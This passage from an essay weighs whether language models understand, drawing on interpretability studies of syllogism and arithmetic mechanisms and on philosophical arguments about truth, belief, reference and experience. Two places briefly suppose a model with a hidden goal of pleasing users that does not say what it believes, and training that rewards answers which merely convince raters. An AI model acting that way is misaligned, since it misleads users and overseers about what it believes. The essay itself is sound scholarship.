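A model can also have a general mechanism but not rely on it. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the mechanism that GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model, uses to complete simple syllogisms, such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are C." They gave the model everything except the final letter.

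The early layers favor the wrong answer, B, because "all A are" came before B in the first premise. A later component detects that B occurs twice and lowers its score, and other components carry C to the end. This mechanism works whichever letters the researchers use. Removing it damages the model's performance, and the model can still do the task when the mechanism is kept and the other components of the same kind are disabled.

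When ordinary words replace the letters, the model still needs this mechanism, but other components that carry knowledge of the world interfere with it. As a result, models are less likely to accept a valid argument concluding that apples are institutions than an equally valid one concluding that apples are fruits.

The mechanism may be a kind of shortcut. Lowering the score of the repeated term gives the right answer for this form of argument, but not for "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are". Here the repeated term, B, is the only correct ending, because the premises don't show whether any A are C. Kim and colleagues checked that the mechanism carries over to other forms, but they tested only valid ones. They conclude that it doesn't amount to abstract logic.

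### Which abilities depend on widely shared weights?

All of these studies look at one task at a time. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to sort a model's weights more generally. Suppose we change the weights slightly in some direction and measure the average *loss*, which is how badly the model predicts text, over many texts. If the loss rises steeply, many of the texts must depend on that direction. If it barely changes, few do, because even a large effect on a handful of texts has little effect on the average.

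The researchers took three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, and removed the components with the least effect on the average. They then compared the model's accuracy on various tasks before and after the removal.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
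| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one problem, the edited model correctly worked out that three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep, using the same words as before the edit, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. Among facts, accuracy fell most on rare ones. It fell by 78% on who runs which company, but hardly changed on each country's largest city.

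Beckmann and Queloz take this as systematic evidence that a model contains mechanisms of very different quality. It is good evidence that reciting and reasoning depend on partly separate weights, but weaker evidence about which abilities rest on principles, because the method measures how *widely* the model uses a component. A perfect mechanism for addition would look much like a memorised passage if few of the sampled texts involved sums. Merullo and colleagues accept that arithmetic may have got worse either because the model had memorised sums or because exact calculation needs narrowly used components.

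### Can we trust a mixture?

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that language models understand some things, but through a "motley mix" of mechanisms. They compare a model to a huge committee whose members differ enormously in expertise and mostly work alone. Some members recite, some follow crude rules of thumb and a few apply real principles, and the committee's answer combines the work of all of them.

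They think this undermines trust. We rely on experts in new situations partly because we think their answers are guided by a few principles that will still hold. A model's long record of right answers doesn't show which of its mechanisms produced them. Even if researchers find a sound mechanism inside the model, others may override it, as they do in the syllogisms.

People also rely on a mixture of principles and shortcuts. Most know the one-digit addition table by heart and estimate larger sums. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that people, like models, judge syllogisms more accurately when the content supports the logic. If relying partly on shortcuts ruled out understanding, it would rule out most human understanding too.

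Beckmann and Queloz accept that people use shortcuts, but argue that people can notice a shortcut, override it, and look for a simpler principle that covers more. This is a real difference from a model that answers at once, but a much smaller one from a model that reasons in writing first. In Pashby's experiments (section 5), the gap between familiar and made-up words almost disappeared when the models could write out their steps. A model can also write out the column addition that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly said it had used. The mixture thesis is therefore strongest for immediate answers, which we should compare with people's snap judgements.

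A mixture is not always unreliable either. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off one type of heuristic, the models still got most of the affected sums right, because other heuristics also supported the right answers. The greater problem for trust is that we can't easily predict which sums or syllogisms a particular model will get wrong. If a child knows the times tables up to 12, we can guess that 13 × 17 will cause trouble. We can't guess as well with a model, so we have to test it more widely than we would test a person, or examine its internal workings.

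It is unclear whether larger models depend less on shortcuts. Anthropic found that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, which suggests that general mechanisms become more common with size. Kim and colleagues found that larger models use more complicated sets of components for syllogisms, and suspect that knowledge of the world interferes more as models grow. Both could be true, since a larger model has room for more principles and more special cases. All the models in these studies are far weaker than those behind the new proofs in section 5.

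Researchers could test this directly by repeating the knock-out experiments on models of increasing size from one family, before and after each model is trained in reasoning. If larger or better-trained models depend less on shortcuts, switching off their narrow mechanisms should cause fewer new errors, especially on problems unlike those in their training data.

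## Does understanding also need truth, contact with the world or awareness?

Some philosophers would deny that a future model understands falling stones even if it relied on no shortcuts, applied one formula to every stone, and passed all six tests. They might object that its formula is false, that it has no beliefs, that it has never come across a stone, or that it experiences nothing when it answers. None of the six tests is designed to measure these things.

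### Can a false law give understanding?

Jonathan Kvanvig proposes that a person who understands a subject can be wrong about its details but not about anything central to it. Philosophers call a requirement of truth *factivity*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that without one, two people could understand a subject equally well even though each denied everything the other believed about it, and a sufficiently coherent drug-induced delusion would count as understanding. We also withdraw claims to understanding when we turn out to be wrong. A student who fails an exam says "I thought I understood this" rather than "I used to understand this".

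Catherine Elgin argues that factivity doesn't fit science. Copernicus held that the Earth goes around the Sun in a circle. The orbit is really an ellipse, but his theory was still a great advance in understanding. Scientists also use laws that they know are false, such as the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, T its temperature, n the amount of gas and R a constant. The law treats molecules as points that take up no space and don't attract each other. No such gas exists, yet the law correctly predicts that squeezing the air in a syringe into half the space will roughly double its pressure if the temperature stays the same.

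Duncan Pritchard replies that a physicist can *accept* the law as a useful fiction without believing it, so she needn't believe anything false. If she took it for the literal truth, she would understand gases less well. Strevens adds that the false assumption conveys something true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks setting the forces between distant molecules to zero shows that these forces make no difference to the behaviour we are explaining. On Dellsén's view, knowing this is part of understanding gases.

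These replies work well for the gas law but not for Copernicus, who presumably believed that the planets moved in circles. He still seems to have partly understood the planets. This is difficult for Kvanvig to accept, because on his view a single false central belief rules out understanding. He would need to explain why the shape of the orbits isn't central.

We can use Pritchard's distinction to test a model that has a false but predictive internal law, by asking it about a hammer, a feather and a skydiver, in air and in a vacuum. If it stops using d = 0.5 × g × t² when air resistance matters, it is treating the formula as a physicist would. If it predicts that a feather falls 44.1 metres through still air in 3 seconds, it either treats the formula as literally true or hasn't learned when it fails. EQUATION can't pass this test because it has no variable for air. For the orbit model in section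 7, the formulas fitted to its answers about force weren't even good approximations.

We can therefore observe whether a law is true, where it fails and whether the system allows for this, but not whether someone with a false central belief deserves the word "understanding". The answer makes little difference here because the what-if and causal-use tests already compare a system with the world. If we accepted Kvanvig's requirement, we would only have to narrow our claim about EQUATION to objects falling in a vacuum, as in section 3.

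### Does a model believe what it represents?

Grimm and Khalifa think understanding is a kind of knowledge, and knowledge normally requires belief. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask separately whether language models represent the world and whether they have beliefs about it. They think the evidence for representation is strong. Different philosophical theories of representation require an internal state to carry information, affect behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, or result from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue, based partly on the Othello experiments, that language models meet all five conditions.

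Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs. *Interpretationists* hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. *Representationalists* hold that a belief is an internal representation with the right role in guiding what the system does. On the interpretationist view, agents that write software are good evidence for belief, since they make a plan, carry it out over many steps and change it when a test fails. But users set these agents' goals, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Small changes in wording can also make a model behave very differently, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious problem.

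They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate, short-lived agent with its own beliefs. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply makes a model's answers weaker evidence of what it understands, so we would need the internal tests even more.

The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its owner can change it in response to evidence. A model's weights are fixed after training, but Goldstein and Levinstein point out that models still learn from the prompt. If we tell a model how far a stone fell on an unnamed world, as in section 5, its internal state for gravity should change, and its later answers should change to match.

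Chen and colleagues also mention the option of extending these accounts to representations that aren't beliefs. The extension would have to be limited to representations that the system relies on, because a system can represent a false theory, such as the phlogiston theory from section 2, without relying on it. A language model's training text probably covers both phlogiston and oxygen. The simplest phlogiston theory implies that the ash of burnt magnesium weighs less than the metal did, while the oxygen theory correctly implies that it weighs more. We should credit a model with understanding only if it relies on the oxygen theory when we ask what will really happen, however we word the question. The causal-use test can check this.

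This replacement for belief leaves out confidence, which matters less. Wilkenfeld's *Challenger* scientist (section 2) seems to understand the explosion even though he is only 30% sure of its cause. If models turned out to have no beliefs, the tests could still show that a model represents a dependence and uses it, although we couldn't call this knowledge.

### Can words mean anything to a system that has only words?

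In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of instructions. People pass him messages in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the instructions, and passes back replies that make perfect sense to a Chinese speaker. Searle claims that the man doesn't understand Chinese. He argues that a computer does no more than the man, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

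Searle's Chinese Room argument is more general than Block's argument about a machine that looks up its replies. The rule book in Searle's room could be a huge table, or it could contain variables and equations for falling stones. The man using it would find the Chinese symbols equally meaningless in both cases, so Searle would still deny that the room understands even if it passed all six tests.

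The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and the whole room may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But a defender of the reply can say that the memorised program is a second system in the same head, and that the man's ignorance isn't evidence about whether that system understands. No observation could settle the disagreement, because both sides agree about everything the man and the book do.

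If the man with the memorised book heard "bring me a stone" in Chinese, he could give a sensible reply but wouldn't know what to fetch. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar point about language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus that has never seen anything on land listens in, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and starts replying to one of them. Bender and Koller argue that when this person asks how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus will fail to give a useful answer. In their view, meaning is a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, and nobody could work out those intentions from the words alone.

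*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) drops the prediction that the octopus would fail, because language models could already give plausible answers to such questions. In its version, the castaways may never notice the change. The testable part of the argument has therefore done badly, leaving the claim that the octopus's messages would mean nothing, however good they were.

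Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree with this claim about language models. They think that what matters is *reference*, the relation between a representation and the thing it is about. Linking the word "stone" to a picture of a stone doesn't provide this, since a picture is another representation. They argue that an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions:

- It carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
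- Evolution, learning or training has selected it because it carries that information.

The second condition explains how a state can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire but never misrepresents it. Some neurons in the visual system evolved to detect edges, so if one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene.

Language models can meet the first condition through the people who wrote their training text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still talk about it, because what they have read or heard goes back to someone who has. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to further training in which people rank a model's answers, partly by whether they are true. This training tends to preserve internal states that help the model give true answers. In a 2026 summary of the final version of their paper, they add more tentatively that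 predicting text alone may be enough in restricted domains such as board games.

This seems to be a good answer to the claim that a model's words *can't* refer to anything, but it has weak points. People reward answers that look true to them, so training may partly select for answers that convince them. This matters less when answers are tested against the world or by a proof checker. A person who has only read about uranium has still handled other metals, whereas a model trained only on text depends on people for everything. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this a substantial difference. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the right kind of connection to look for but considers the problem unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that reference is enough for understanding.

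Some evidence suggests that a model trained on text needs very little help to connect its words to something new. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who showed GPT-3 the numerical codes that computers use for various reds. GPT-3 could then work out the codes for blues, so it must already have had some information about how the colours are related. But the codes are also text, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-3 could connect the words or the codes to actual colours, only to each other.

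Many newer models learn from images, and some learn to control robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a camera or a robotic body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model that receives images might represent only patterns of pixels. It matters more whether training preserves the internal states that help a robot act successfully, as it may in systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics.

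To check whether a model has the right connection to the world, we would have to look at its training as well as its present behaviour and activations. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. It has never talked to a second, very similar Alex, but doing so instead would have left it in exactly the same internal state. If we think it understands only the first Alex, we must be relying on its history.

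Requiring contact would therefore mostly limit *what* a system can understand. If someone had generated EQUATION's formula at random, EQUATION would pass the same tests, but we might say that it understands a piece of algebra and not falling stones. Contact is also not enough for understanding. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has excellent contact with falling stones but understands very little about them. Contact seems to matter less in mathematics. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the meaning of "and" or "or" may consist entirely in its relations to other expressions, and the same could be true of much of arithmetic.

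Searle's conclusion is more damaging to the six tests. If running a program can never be enough for understanding, no test result could show that a model understands anything just by running its program.

### Does understanding have to feel like something?

Chen and colleagues give a good example of why understanding might require experience. The Sun has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth. Most people learn more from seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn than from reading that number, and some philosophers think that the ability to imagine such things is essential to understanding. A model without experience could calculate that if the Sun were 22 centimetres across, the Earth would be about 2 millimetres across. It could answer any what-if question about their sizes, so these questions would not reveal anything it still lacked.

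The case is stronger for understanding people. The philosopher Stephen Turner discusses a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The daughter can use the word but hasn't had the experience. Similarly, a psychologist could work out how all of Abraham Lincoln's hopes and fears depended on each other and still not know what it was like to be Lincoln. Critics reply that having an experience doesn't explain it. Many people have been in love without understanding why they behaved as they did.

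Another common objection is that the feeling of understanding is unreliable. The philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out that a bad explanation can satisfy people completely, and conspiracy theories often do. De Regt argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and Keil's studies of bicycles and helicopters support the claim that it isn't sufficient. This is a good reason not to trust a person or chatbot that reports a sudden insight. But it doesn't show that understanding needs no experience, just as people's frequent mistakes about what they see don't show that seeing involves no experience.

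Chen and colleagues suggest a better reply, that experience may cause understanding without being part of it. Perhaps a person can build a good internal model of love only by being in love, but the understanding is the model, not the feeling. A machine might then build a similar model from what millions of people have written about love. We could test this for grief by asking a language model, people who have been bereaved and people who haven't what would comfort or hurt a bereaved person in various situations. If the language model predicted this as well as the bereaved people and better than the others, experience would not be necessary for that part of understanding grief, though it could still be necessary for knowing what grief is like.

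There is no agreed way to measure experience, so we can't currently find out whether a model has any. If experience is needed to understand only some subjects, such as love or pain, this doesn't affect the tests for subjects like falling stones and arithmetic. If all understanding requires experience, even a perfect result on the six tests wouldn't show that a model understands. A failure would still count against the model, because even a conscious pupil who has no idea how a change in gravity would affect a falling stone doesn't understand falling stones.
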